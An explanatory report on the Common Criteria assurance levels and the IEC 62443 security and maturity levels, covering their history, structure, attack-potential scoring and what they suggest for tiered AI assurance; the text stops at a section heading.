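# Common Criteria and IEC 62443 assurance levels, and what they offer as models for tiered AI assurance

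## What security certificates grade, and where the two schemes came from

Common Criteria and IEC 62443 are international standards for certifying the security of products. Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, covers information technology such as firewalls, operating systems, databases and smart cards. IEC 62443 covers the equipment and software that control factories, power grids and other industrial plants. Under both, an independent body examines a product against published requirements and issues a certificate. Both use numbered levels, but the levels measure different things.

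### The buyer's problem

A government agency that buys a firewall has no practical way to audit what is inside it, so it relies on a certificate. Patel's *SoK* (2026) opens with this case. Patel, a former evaluator at an accredited American laboratory, catalogues the ways evaluations go wrong.

Common Criteria (2022) separates two things the agency would like to know about its security controls: whether they are sufficient, meaning that they counter the threats if they work as claimed, and whether they are correct, meaning that they do work as claimed. Many owners lack the knowledge or resources to judge either point and would rather not rely on the developer's word, so they order an evaluation. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) already described purchasers using independent evaluations to check vendors' security claims.

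Buyers often have to choose certified products. Patel notes that in the United States, products for national security systems need certification against requirements published by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme. A vendor without the certificate cannot sell into that market.

### Process, product and depth of testing

A product requirement concerns what the finished product does or withstands. In the firewall example, the device must drop traffic that no rule permits, lock an account after repeated wrong passwords, and refuse outdated encryption. An engineer can check all of this by testing the device.

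A process requirement concerns how the vendor works. For example, it may require that a second engineer review every change to the code, or that the vendor be able to list exactly which source files went into the version it ships. Examining the product gives almost no evidence about either, so someone has to read the vendor's records or visit its offices.

The depth of testing is separate from the requirements a product meets. Suppose two firewalls meet the same requirements. For one, the laboratory read the manual and ran a sample of tests. For the other, it also studied the design, read source code and spent weeks trying to break in. The second firewall has no extra features, but its buyer has better grounds for believing that its features work.

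Evaluators look at how a product was developed, as well as at the product itself, because vulnerabilities can enter during development. Common Criteria lists their sources as poor design, accidental errors during development, deliberately added malicious code, and poor configuration management (loose control over which version is which). Bench tests will find some of these vulnerabilities but will probably miss a back door that opens only on a secret input. Controlling who can alter the code is a better defence against that. Checking the process is not enough either, since a vendor with immaculate records can faithfully build a bad design. The standard therefore has evaluators test the product, examine its design and, in some evaluations, inspect the physical security of the place where the vendor develops it.

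A hybrid scheme combines process requirements with product requirements and testing. Many schemes are not hybrids. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its information security, but not for its products. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar range among software standards, from those focused on the product, through those focused on development and maintenance, to those focused on the organisation.

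Common Criteria and IEC 62443 combine product requirements, process requirements and testing in different ways. Common Criteria has one catalogue of functional requirements for the product and another of assurance requirements, which cover both how the vendor must develop and deliver the product and what the evaluator must do. The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) grade process and depth of testing together, and they grade nothing else. A product with a high EAL has been examined in depth, but it may still have few protections or the wrong ones.

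IEC 62443 covers process and product in separate documents. According to IEC, part 4-1 sets out how a supplier should develop secure products, part 4-2 gives technical requirements for individual components, and part 3-3 does the same for whole control systems. The standard's four Security Levels match a set of countermeasures to the strength of an attacker, while maturity levels grade the supplier's process. "Level 4" in one scheme therefore has no counterpart in the other, which people proposing levels for a new field can easily forget.

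### Who takes part, and what they sign

Five parties recur in any account of these schemes:

- the vendor, who makes the product, states what it does and produces the evidence;
- the laboratory, usually a private company with official accreditation, which tests the product and checks the evidence;
- the certification body, which reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate (in Germany this is the BSI, the federal office for information security);
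- the national scheme, meaning the rules and procedures under which a country runs evaluations, and loosely the organisation in charge of them;
- the buyer, whom the Common Criteria text calls a consumer or risk owner.

The people who oversee the laboratories, whom Ferreira and colleagues call "meta-evaluators", are there to keep a pass from one laboratory roughly equal to a pass from another. The more than thirty countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement also accept one another's certificates, within limits.

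The parties are slightly different in industrial security. The buyer is an "asset owner", the company that runs the plant, and a service provider often works between it and the vendor, assembling many vendors' products into one working system. IEC describes a certification programme under the IECEE, its conformity assessment arm, that certifies a supplier's development process as well as components and control systems.

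This report uses three terms from Common Criteria. The Target of Evaluation (TOE) is the part of the product that is evaluated. For a firewall, it might include the filtering software and the administrator's login but exclude the cloud console sold alongside them. The Security Target (ST) is the vendor's document stating what is being evaluated, the threats considered, the assumptions made and the requirements to be met. A Protection Profile (PP) is a set of security requirements for one category of product, such as firewalls, that many vendors' Security Targets can follow.

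A certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. Patel stresses that it does not cover other settings, the next software version, or anything outside the TOE boundary, even the feature customers use most. A certified product may still have vulnerabilities.

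### The Orange Book

The American criteria came first and grew out of a military problem. Around 1970 the armed forces were moving from computers that ran batches of jobs in a locked vault to machines that many people used at once. Some units wanted to keep classified data on machines that people without clearance could also use. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is an insider's account of what followed. Lipner wrote on the problem for the Air Force's technical advisers in 1971, commented on the criteria before publication, and later ran secure development at Microsoft.

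At first the government paid contractors to build secure operating systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Department of Defense official, steered it towards publishing criteria and evaluating the products that commercial vendors were building anyway. This led to the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC) of August 1983, known as the Orange Book after its cover. A new centre inside the National Security Agency ran the evaluations. Its evaluators came from government and federally funded research centres, and no commercial laboratories were involved. Chokhani (1992) described the programme as a joint effort in which manufacturers developed the products with their own resources.

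The Orange Book had seven classes, from D (minimal protection) up through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (verified design). Each class was a fixed bundle of requirements for features, development process and scrutiny. At B2, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a product needed stronger authentication, its developer needed stringent configuration management, and its internal structure had to permit more thorough testing and review. A vendor who wanted the deeper examination therefore had to build the features that came with it. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a security practitioner's look back at the criteria after thirty years, counts the bundles as a strength because they were well thought out, and a problem because they suited so few kinds of system.

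The sponsors expected vendors to enter at C2 and climb, but few did. Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above, which he attributes mostly to a lack of customers. His yearly counts add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product, and 60 of them were at C2 or B1.

Vendors complained about the work involved. The criteria left room for argument over, for example, which objects inside an operating system needed access controls, and the evaluators made the final decision. A 1988 entry in the online forum that vendors and evaluators shared defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also wanted more design documentation than the lower classes seemed to require, saying they could not understand the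 systems without it. Vendors hired people to write it, but their own developers did not use it. Much of this testimony comes from the vendors' side, and Lipner acknowledges that the evaluators were trying to apply the criteria rigorously and consistently.

The other complaint was that evaluations were slow, and Windows NT is the familiar example. Microsoft released version 4.0 in 1996, but the government did not announce that it had passed at C2 until 2 December 1999 (Microsoft, *Windows NT C2 Evaluations*, 1999), a few weeks before the next version went on sale.

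Schaefer, one of the book's contributors, points out in his retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes explicitly addressed standalone computers. An earlier version of Windows NT held its C2 rating as a standalone machine. Novell, a competitor with an interest in saying so, told customers that connecting an NT machine to anything took it out of its evaluated configuration. A rating that didn't cover networked use was of limited value for a server operating system in the 1990s. Microsoft conceded in *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* that not all customers would use the evaluated configuration.

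Lipner thinks the Orange Book's negatives outweigh its positives, though he grants that most major vendors sought C2 ratings and that the features C2 required are now common. He says it is an open question whether vendors would have added those features anyway.

### Common Criteria and IEC 62443

The American programme accepted only American vendors, and other governments responded with criteria of their own. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1990. ITSEC separated security features from the scrutiny they received, which the Orange Book had graded together. A vendor chose which security features to claim and listed them in a Security Target, and a scale from E0 to E6 graded only how closely evaluators had examined them. Canada followed in 1993 with the Canadian Trusted Computer Product Evaluation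 Criteria (CTCPEC), which drew on both the Orange Book and ITSEC.

Vendors who sold on both sides of the Atlantic now had to have the same product evaluated twice. The governments decided to merge their criteria more because of that expense than because of any new idea about security. Talks began in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade Common Criteria had replaced the Orange Book and largely replaced ITSEC, with ISO and IEC adopting the text as ISO/IEC 15408. The merged standard kept ITSEC's Security Target and, like ITSEC, specified a product's security features separately from how closely they would be examined. This made it usable for almost any product, but it also gave vendors considerable control over what the evaluation would cover. Common Criteria itself warns that a poor choice of product, property or method can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

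The last major revision of the Common Criteria is CC:2022, the first since 2017. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of the standard's introductory part, replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026. The main changes listed in its foreword are to terminology and the wording of conformance claims, along with corrections of errors, so the general model remains the same.

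IEC 62443 began outside the military, at the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for people who build and run industrial control systems. Cosman dates the society's ISA99 committee to 2002 in *ISA99 Holds Virtual Plenary Meetings*, and the publication of its first standard to 2007 in *The ISA-99 Industrial Automation and Control Systems Security standards*. The committee later developed the series jointly with an IEC working group, hence the IEC number. These industrial origins help explain how the series is organized. A plant combines components from many suppliers, some of them very old, and its security depends on the operator and the integrator as much as on any one device. The series therefore has parts for each of them, whereas Common Criteria concentrates on the product and takes its surroundings as given.

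People who design assurance schemes for AI, some of which also have numbered levels, have a practical reason to study these two, because both have been running long enough to leave a record. Orange Book evaluations go back to 1984, Common Criteria has operated since the late 1990s, and the first ISA standards are nearly twenty years old. Ferreira and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on Common Criteria and on DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. They argue for this kind of comparison because experts tend to know one standard well and may miss how another field handled the same conflict, and because testing a new standard could take ten years. Lipner offers his history as a cautionary tale for policymakers who want to mandate better security. The schemes may not fit AI well. Patel lists AI components among the open problems for Common Criteria itself, because its evaluations assume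 a fixed configuration at one point in time.

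## How a Common Criteria assurance level is built

Every Security Target lists functional requirements for the product and assurance requirements for the vendor and the evaluators. An EAL is a predefined set of assurance requirements only. The vendor, or whoever wrote the Protection Profile that the vendor follows, chooses the functional requirements.

### Functional requirements

Vendors can usually choose functional requirements from Part 2 of the standard, a catalogue that ISO (2026) describes as meeting the common security needs of many IT products. Its classes include security audit, cryptographic support, protection of user data and access to the product.

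Many entries have blanks for the Security Target or Protection Profile author to fill in. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB), the committee that maintains the text, gives an example from a profile for network devices in *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). The product must be able to protect a communication channel with IPsec, SSH, TLS or HTTPS, and the author selects from the four. An author who selects IPsec must then include further requirements specific to IPsec. Authors can also supply their own values, add detail to a requirement, or use the same requirement several times. Two firewall vendors who work from the same catalogue can therefore make very different promises.

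### The six classes of assurance requirement

The assurance requirements come from a second catalogue, Part 3, which contains the components that make up the EALs (ISO, 2026). Each component has a code. In AVA_VAN.3, for example, AVA is the class (vulnerability assessment), VAN is a family in that class (vulnerability analysis), and 3 is the grade. A higher grade in the same family means more rigour, wider scope or greater depth.

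Six classes matter for the evaluation of an ordinary product. Most of them fall clearly under either "process" or "product", although these labels are not part of the standard.

The life-cycle support class (ALC) covers the vendor's processes. Its families address how the vendor controls versions of the product, which items it keeps under that control, how it delivers the product to customers, how it secures the development site, which life-cycle model it follows, and which development tools it uses. Evaluators assess the site's security by looking at things such as who can log in to the development systems, how the vendor grants and changes access rights, and what stops outsiders from entering the building.

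Most of the Development (ADV) class concerns the product rather than the process of developing it. The vendor must describe the finished product's interfaces and design, and explain how it stops attackers from bypassing or tampering with its protections. From EAL4, the vendor must also provide source code. These requirements mostly do not dictate how the vendor's engineers should work. One ADV family, on internal structure, sets requirements for the product itself. From EAL5, the code must be well structured, and at EAL6 it must also have no unnecessary complexity.

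Guidance documents (AGD) are the manuals, which belong on the product side because they ship with the product. An administrator's manual must describe, for each type of user, the functions and privileges that need controlling, and must include suitable warnings. The AGD components are the same at all seven levels.

Three of the four families in the Tests class (ATE) are mainly process requirements. They cover whether the vendor ran tests and recorded the results, how many of the interfaces those tests reached, and how far into the design they went. Under the fourth family, the laboratory tests the product itself.

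Vulnerability assessment (AVA) has one relevant family, AVA_VAN, in which evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. It is the clearest product requirement because the result depends on whether the product withstands the attacks.

The remaining class, Security Target evaluation (ASE), covers the Security Target document itself rather than the product or process. Evaluators check, among other things, whether the document's requirements would counter the threats it lists. The class hardly changes with the assurance level. The vendor can simply state the functional requirements at EAL1, but must derive them from threats and security objectives at EAL2 and above. CCMB's corrections of October 2025 narrowed this difference slightly by adding a security problem definition to EAL1.

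Each component is made up of three kinds of element. For the administrator's manual, one element requires the developer to supply the manual, others specify what it must contain, and another requires the evaluator to confirm that the contents are there. CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) divides the evaluator's part into work units, the smallest pieces of evaluation work. The verbs in a work unit have fixed meanings. To "check" something is to make a simple comparison that needs no expertise, while to "examine" it is to analyse it using judgement. The methodology is 471 pages long, largely because it covers the classes this way, component by component.

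### The seven levels

An EAL is a fixed package of these components. CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (2022) defines all seven levels. The table below shows what each level adds to the one before, either a component from a new family or a higher grade in a family already present. Entries omit the class prefix, so FSP.2 in the ADV column stands for ADV_FSP.2.

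| Level and name | ADV (design) | ALC (life cycle) | ATE (tests) | AVA (vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | FSP.1 | CMC.1, CMS.1 | IND.1 | VAN.1 |
| EAL2, structurally tested | ARC.1, FSP.2, TDS.1 | CMC.2, CMS.2, DEL.1 | COV.1, FUN.1, IND.2 | VAN.2 |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | FSP.3, TDS.2 | CMC.3, CMS.3, DVS.1, LCD.1 | COV.2, DPT.1 | no change |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | FSP.4, IMP.1, TDS.3 | CMC.4, CMS.4, TAT.1 | no change | VAN.3 |
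| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | FSP.5, INT.2, TDS.4 | CMS.5, TAT.2 | DPT.3 | VAN.4 |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | IMP.2, INT.3, SPM.1, TDS.5 | CMC.5, DVS.2, TAT.3 | COV.3, FUN.2 | VAN.5 |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | FSP.6, TDS.6 | LCD.2 | DPT.4, IND.3 | no change |

The ADV families are security architecture (ARC), functional specification (FSP), design (TDS), source code or its hardware equivalent (IMP), internal structure (INT) and formal model (SPM). The ALC families are configuration management capabilities and scope (CMC and CMS), delivery (DEL), development security (DVS), life-cycle definition (LCD) and tools (TAT). The ATE families are coverage (COV), depth (DPT), the vendor's functional tests (FUN) and independent testing (IND).

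With the 2025 corrections, EAL1 has 14 components and EAL7 has 26, counting the ASE and AGD components. A package has at most one component from each family and must include every assurance component that those components depend on. Nobody can select individual elements to make a level less demanding. ISO (2026) published a new edition of Part 5 in April 2026, and a summary of it from the standards shop iTeh, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026), still lists the levels from EAL1 to EAL7.

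Each level balances confidence against cost and feasibility, and CCMB describes the situation that each one suits. EAL1 is for cases where the threats are not serious, and a laboratory should be able to complete the evaluation cheaply and without the developer's help. EAL2 needs the developer's cooperation but should demand no more effort than good commercial practice. EAL6 is for premium products that protect valuable assets against significant risks. EAL7 is for extremely high-risk situations, and for now it is practical only where the security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis.

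Part 5 also has packages for products that the EALs do not suit well. Three composed assurance packages (A, B and C) apply to a product assembled from parts that have been evaluated or are being evaluated. CC:2022 introduced multi-assurance evaluation, which allows different parts of one product to have different sets of assurance requirements.

### From EAL2 to EAL4

Suppose the vendor of the firewall has an EAL2 certificate and a customer asks for EAL4. The vendor has already given the laboratory a specification of the interfaces that enforce security, a basic description of the design, and its own test results. It has also shown that it uses a configuration management system and delivers the product securely. To reach EAL4, it must add five components and raise six others to a higher grade.

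Three of the eleven changes concern design evidence. The interface specification must cover every interface to the firewall's security functions. The design description, which could stop at large subsystems at EAL2, must describe individual modules. The vendor must also make the source code of all the security functions available, and the evaluators read part of it to check whether the firewall works as the design documents describe.

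Five changes are in the life-cycle class, more than in any other, and these are the ones that alter the vendor's working habits:

- Configuration management must include controls on who may change what, procedures for accepting changes, and automation.
- The items under that control must include the source code and the records of reported problems, as well as the parts of the finished product.
- The vendor must identify the measures that protect its development site and systems.
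- It must define a life-cycle model, meaning the stages through which it develops and maintains the product.
- It must use well-defined development tools, such as a compiler whose behaviour is documented.

Two more changes concern the vendor's tests. At EAL2 the vendor gives evidence that its tests correspond to interfaces in the specification. At EAL4 it must analyze that coverage and also test the firewall against its basic design. Both requirements begin at EAL3, and the ATE class is the same at EAL3 and EAL4. The laboratory's own testing is also the same from EAL2 to EAL6. It confirms a selection of the vendor's results and runs independent tests.

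The last change is to vulnerability analysis. The evaluators search more thoroughly, using source code and a fuller design, and the firewall has to resist a more capable attacker.

The vendor must fix any serious flaw the evaluators find, so the firewall may improve during the evaluation, but its list of security functions can stay the same.

CCMB considers EAL4 the highest level at which a vendor is likely to find it economical to take an existing product through evaluation. This is probably because EAL5 requires the security functions themselves to be well structured. A vendor can write missing documents for old code, but if the code is tangled, the vendor may have to rewrite those functions. CCMB expects that developers of EAL5 products will probably have designed them with that level in mind, in which case it does not expect the extra cost to be large.

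### What formal methods add

The top three levels are named for how formally the vendor describes its product. An informal description is ordinary prose with defined terms. A semi-formal one also has a restricted syntax, and CCMB's examples include state-transition diagrams, natural language with a limited sentence structure, and program source code with supporting explanation. A formal description adds rules of inference that let its author prove statements about it mathematically. Each step removes some ambiguity and makes errors easier to find.

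EAL5 requires a semi-formal specification and design. EAL6 adds a requirement for proof, through the component ADV_SPM.1. The vendor builds a mathematical model of the security functions and states the properties it should have, based on the functional requirements and security objectives in the Security Target. For the firewall, one property might be that no packet crosses from the outside network to the inside unless a rule permits it. The vendor proves that the model has this property, then must show that the specification of the real firewall preserves it, because the product could behave differently from the model.

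The rigor required of that second argument depends on the specification. At EAL6, both the specification and the demonstration are semi-formal. At EAL7, the vendor adds a formal specification, must formally prove its connection to the model, and must also present the high-level design formally. CCMB corrected this part of the standard because the 2022 text attached the two kinds of argument to the wrong components, and its descriptions of EAL6 and EAL7 still referred to a model of selected security policies rather than of the security functions.

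Neither EAL6 nor EAL7 requires a proof about the source code. Other components provide assurance that the code matches the design. EAL6 requires a complete mapping between the two, and EAL7 requires the vendor to test down to the level of the implementation. At EAL7 the laboratory must also confirm all of the vendor's test results, rather than the selection it confirms at lower levels.

The shared instructions for evaluators are less detailed at EAL7. CCMB's methodology spends about eight pages on the design component used at EAL6, but about a page or less on each of four components found only at EAL7 (ADV_FSP.6, ADV_TDS.6, ATE_DPT.4 and ATE_IND.3). National schemes presumably have to decide much of the procedure themselves, which makes it harder to know whether two EAL7 certificates from different countries involved the same work.

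### Augmentation

Certificates often carry a level with a plus sign, such as EAL4+, which means that the vendor has augmented the package. The vendor can add a component from a family that the EAL does not include, or replace a component with a higher one from the same family. It can also write its own assurance requirement if nothing in the catalogue expresses it.

CCMB requires anyone who augments an EAL to justify the added component. It does not allow anyone to remove a component, so a vendor that meets everything in EAL4 except the source code requirement cannot claim "EAL4 minus". A vendor also cannot augment a Security Target that claims exact conformance to a Protection Profile, because exact conformance means adding nothing to the profile and omitting nothing from it. The American scheme, which no longer uses EALs, relies on profiles that require exact conformance.

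The plus sign in a label such as EAL4+ does not identify what the vendor added, so buyers have to look up the component. A vendor could advertise EAL4+ after adding only ALC_FLR.1, the lowest grade of flaw remediation, which covers how a vendor deals with security flaws after release. A product augmented with AVA_VAN.5, the hardest vulnerability analysis in the standard, could carry the same label, although it has to withstand far more serious attacks.

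Surprisingly, no EAL includes flaw remediation, not even EAL7, so a vendor can reach the top of the scale without showing an evaluator any procedure for handling flaws that customers report. CCMB notes that vendors often add it by augmentation. They also often add a family on development artefacts (ALC_TDA). At the highest grade of ALC_TDA, the developer rebuilds the product from the recorded source code and explains any functional difference between the copy and the original. This would help to expose a product built from different code.

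### Attack potential

An attacker with enough time and money can break almost any product, so a laboratory does not automatically fail a product when it finds a way to break it. The evaluators assess how much effort the attack needs, called the attack potential, using a points system in CCMB's methodology.

The points come from five factors. The first is elapsed time, which covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The second is general expertise in the technology. The third is knowledge of this particular product's design, from what anyone can find online to secrets that only a few of the vendor's staff know. The fourth is the window of opportunity, which is how much access the attacker needs to the product, or how many samples of it. The fifth is equipment.

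| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not possible |
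| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

CCMB assigns no points for the attacker's motivation. It considers motivation relevant, since a determined attacker will acquire more skill and better tools, but finds it difficult to translate motivation into a probability of attack or a value for the asset.

The evaluator adds up the points for each attack that works. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. A low total means that the attack is easy. Each AVA_VAN component has a threshold, and the product fails if even one successful attack scores below it.

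| Component | Part of | How evaluators search for weaknesses | Product fails if a successful attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | survey of public sources | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | public sources and an unstructured analysis of the vendor's documents | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | analysis focused on areas that worried the evaluators | 13 or less |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | methodical analysis, planned in advance | 19 or less |
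| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | methodical analysis, planned in advance | 24 or less |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 have the same threshold and differ only in how evaluators search for vulnerabilities. At both grades, evaluators need to keep up with security mailing lists and vulnerability bulletins. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, CCMB expects them to search conference proceedings and university theses as well. At every grade, evaluators consider whether the vendor has implemented a cryptographic algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm itself is weak.

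### Scoring an attack

A hypothetical flaw in the firewall makes its administrator login page respond to a malformed request with a fragment of its memory, which occasionally contains the key to an administrator's open session. An attacker with that key can log in and switch off the filtering. The firewall's Security Target states that only administrators can change the rules, so the attack violates a functional requirement.

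1. *Elapsed time.* The evaluators estimate three weeks to find the flaw, write a script and collect a usable key. That counts as up to a month: 4 points.
2. *Expertise.* The attacker has to understand how the software handles memory and work out a new attack, which takes an expert: 6 points.
3. *Knowledge of the product.* The manual and the firmware are both on the vendor's public website: 0 points.
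4. *Window of opportunity.* The script needs a few hours of access over the network, which counts as easy: 1 point.
5. *Equipment.* A laptop and free software are enough: 0 points.

The total is 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. The firewall passes AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 but fails AVA_VAN.3 through AVA_VAN.5. It could therefore get an EAL2 or EAL3 certificate with the flaw still in it, but the vendor would have to fix the flaw to get an EAL4 certificate. CCMB calls such a flaw a residual vulnerability, meaning a known flaw that an attacker of the assumed strength could not exploit.

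The result is sensitive to the evaluators' judgement. If they had estimated five weeks of work instead of three, elapsed time would score 7, the total would be 14, and the same firewall with the same flaw would pass AVA_VAN.3. Evaluators often estimate such figures without carrying out the full attack, although they must write down their reasons.

The vendor's assumptions matter even more. If the Security Target assumes that the login page is reachable only from a separate, guarded network, the evaluators may conclude that an attacker has no window of opportunity. The attack then no longer counts against the product at any level, even though the code is unchanged.

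A score can also fall after the certificate is issued. If somebody publishes a working script for the attack, a layman can use it within a day, and the total drops from 11 to 1. CCMB notes that freely distributed tools can take the place of expertise.

The methodology includes its own worked example of a terminal protected by a pass number. Users choose between four and six digits, with no repeats and no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. The worst case is four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 rising and falling runs. The terminal locks after six wrong attempts but resets its count after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make 60 attempts an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours. A layman can do this with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge, and CCMB gives the attack 1 point.

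Even this textbook example has inconsistencies. A strict reading of the points table would give 2 points, one for a time of up to a week and one for easy access. CCMB describes the result as below Basic, although Basic starts at 0 in its own table. The terminal fails every AVA_VAN component either way, but if the score were closer to a threshold, a single point could decide the outcome.

CCMB says that the system's values are "not mathematically proven", lets evaluators use intermediate scores, and accepts that some technologies may need different tables. Simple addition also produces some odd equivalences. An attack that would take a layman seven months scores 19 and one that would take an expert three months scores 16, but both count as Moderate. CCMB also warns that several weaknesses with high individual scores may be easier to exploit in combination. However, evaluators must give their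 reasons for each factor, so a certification body can see where it disagrees with them.

### What the level means to a buyer

An EAL measures how deeply a laboratory examined a product against the vendor's own claims. For example, two firewalls can both have EAL4 certificates even if the Security Target for one covers only packet filtering and secure administrator login, while the Security Target for the other also covers an encrypted tunnel between offices. The laboratory evaluates both products against the same 24 assurance components.

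Suppose both firewalls have the tunnel, both tunnels have the same flaw, and an attacker with modest skills can read the traffic inside. The second firewall fails its evaluation because the attack defeats a protection claimed in its Security Target. The first can still pass because its vendor claimed nothing about the tunnel. A customer who needs the tunnel might do better with a third product that has only an EAL2 certificate but includes the tunnel in its claims.

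The AVA_VAN component comes closest of any part of an EAL to measuring strength, because it is tied to a particular kind of attacker. The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, grades its certificates by AVA_VAN rather than by EAL. The attacker considered at EAL4, which requires AVA_VAN.3, is still fairly weak. A product can meet AVA_VAN.3 even if one expert (6 points) could break it in six weeks (7) with public information (0), ordinary equipment (0) and a few hours of access to the product (1), for a total of 14. At AVA_VAN.5, the hardest grade, a product can pass even if a team of experts from several fields (8) could break it in six months (17) using public information (0), for a total of 25.

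## How IEC 62443 grades process and product separately

IEC 62443 grades product and process on separate scales, whereas an EAL combines process and depth of examination in one number. Security Levels (SLs) measure the protections in a component, a control system or one area of a plant, and maturity levels (MLs) measure the supplier's process. A supplier with an excellent process may still sell a controller (a small industrial computer that opens valves or starts pumps) with few protections, and separate scales make both facts visible.

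### The four parts that matter

IEC 62443 grades process and product separately, mainly through four documents in the series. The *Quick Start Guide* from ISASecure, ISA's certification programme, describes who uses each one.

- Part 3-2 (2020) is for the plant's owner and the integrator who builds its control system. It covers how to assess risk, divide the system into zones, and set a target Security Level for each zone.
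- Part 3-3 (2013) lists security requirements for whole control systems, sorted by Security Level.
- Part 4-1 (2018) lists requirements on how a supplier develops and maintains its products.
- Part 4-2 (2019) does for components what part 3-3 does for systems. It covers embedded devices such as controllers, host devices such as industrial computers, network devices such as switches, and software applications.

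The two scales are separate but linked. According to ISASecure's *Component Security Assurance (CSA) Certification*, part 4-2 requires compliance with part 4-1, so a controller cannot earn any Security Level if its supplier lacks a compliant process.

### The development process

Part 4-1 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018) has 47 requirements in eight practices. They apply to the company that develops and maintains the product, but not to the integrator or the user.

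| Practice | Requirements | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security management | 13 | responsibilities, staff expertise, security of the development environment, control of private keys, components from outside suppliers |
| Specification of security requirements | 5 | the setting in which customers will use the product, a threat model, review of the requirements |
| Secure by design | 4 | design principles, several layers of defence, design reviews |
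| Secure implementation | 2 | implementation reviews, coding standards |
| Security verification and validation testing | 5 | tests of requirements and of defences against known threats, vulnerability testing, penetration testing, independence of testers |
| Management of security-related issues | 6 | receiving, assessing, fixing and disclosing reported flaws |
| Security update management | 5 | testing, documenting and delivering updates |
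| Security guidelines | 7 | instructions for hardening, operating and disposing of the product |

Even the testing practice in Part 4-1 consists of process requirements. The supplier must penetration-test its own product, using testers with the required independence from the developers. Unlike AVA_VAN in Common Criteria, Part 4-1 does not set a score for the attacks the product must survive.

Part 4-1 nevertheless derives partly from Common Criteria. IEC developed it largely from the requirements of an ISASecure process certification, which had drawn on Common Criteria's catalogue of assurance requirements. Other sources were the safety standard IEC 61508, the aircraft software standard DO-178B, and a book on secure development by Michael Howard and Lipner, the Orange Book's critic. Part 4-1 therefore includes counterparts to some of the life-cycle requirements that Common Criteria spreads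 over its levels, but it requires every supplier to meet all of them.

### What separates "documented" from "practised"

The four maturity levels come from CMMI, a model for rating how well organisations run their development work. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, summarises the first three in roughly these terms, and ISAGCA, an industry alliance that ISA founded, describes the fourth.

- ML 1, Initial: the supplier works ad hoc and has not fully documented its process.
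- ML 2, Managed: the supplier has a documented, repeatable process, and its staff have the expertise or training to follow it.
- ML 3, Defined or Practised: the supplier can show that its staff have used the process and can repeat it throughout the organisation.
- ML 4, Improving: the supplier uses metrics to track how well the process performs and improves it over time.

Unlike ML 2, ML 3 requires evidence that a supplier has put its procedures into practice. One requirement, for example, is for a threat model, an analysis of who might attack a product and how. At ML 2, the supplier of a controller could show an auditor its written procedure, a template, and records of the engineers' training. At ML 3, it would also need threat models the engineers had produced for its products, minutes of the meetings where they discussed them, and records of the resulting design changes.

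IEC names this distinction in part 6-1 of the series, a guide to evaluating service providers. The terms include "evidence of existence" and "proof of execution", according to a catalogue summary of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems*.

Records showing that a supplier followed a procedure are stronger evidence than the procedure itself, but they can also mislead. ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Component Security Assurance* (2019), the scheme document for component certification, acknowledges that some suppliers adopting a secure process will create these records for products that predate it. A threat model written for a ten-year-old controller may uncover flaws worth fixing, but it did not influence the original design. Auditors would have to check when the records were created and what changed because of them.

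LDRA notes that a supplier must practise all the process requirements in full to be certified at any maturity level. A higher maturity level therefore indicates a better-established process and adds no requirements, whereas a higher EAL adds process requirements that the level below lacks.

One published process assessment is that of the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that maintains Linux software for industrial products. CIP reports that its assessor, BV, identified gaps for the project to fix and completed the assessment against part 4-1 in August 2024. The project met most of the requirements by reusing the development processes of Debian, the Linux distribution it builds on, and of other projects whose code it uses. Manufacturers that use CIP's software can refer to the project's documents but have to adapt them to their own products.

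### Security Levels and the attackers behind them

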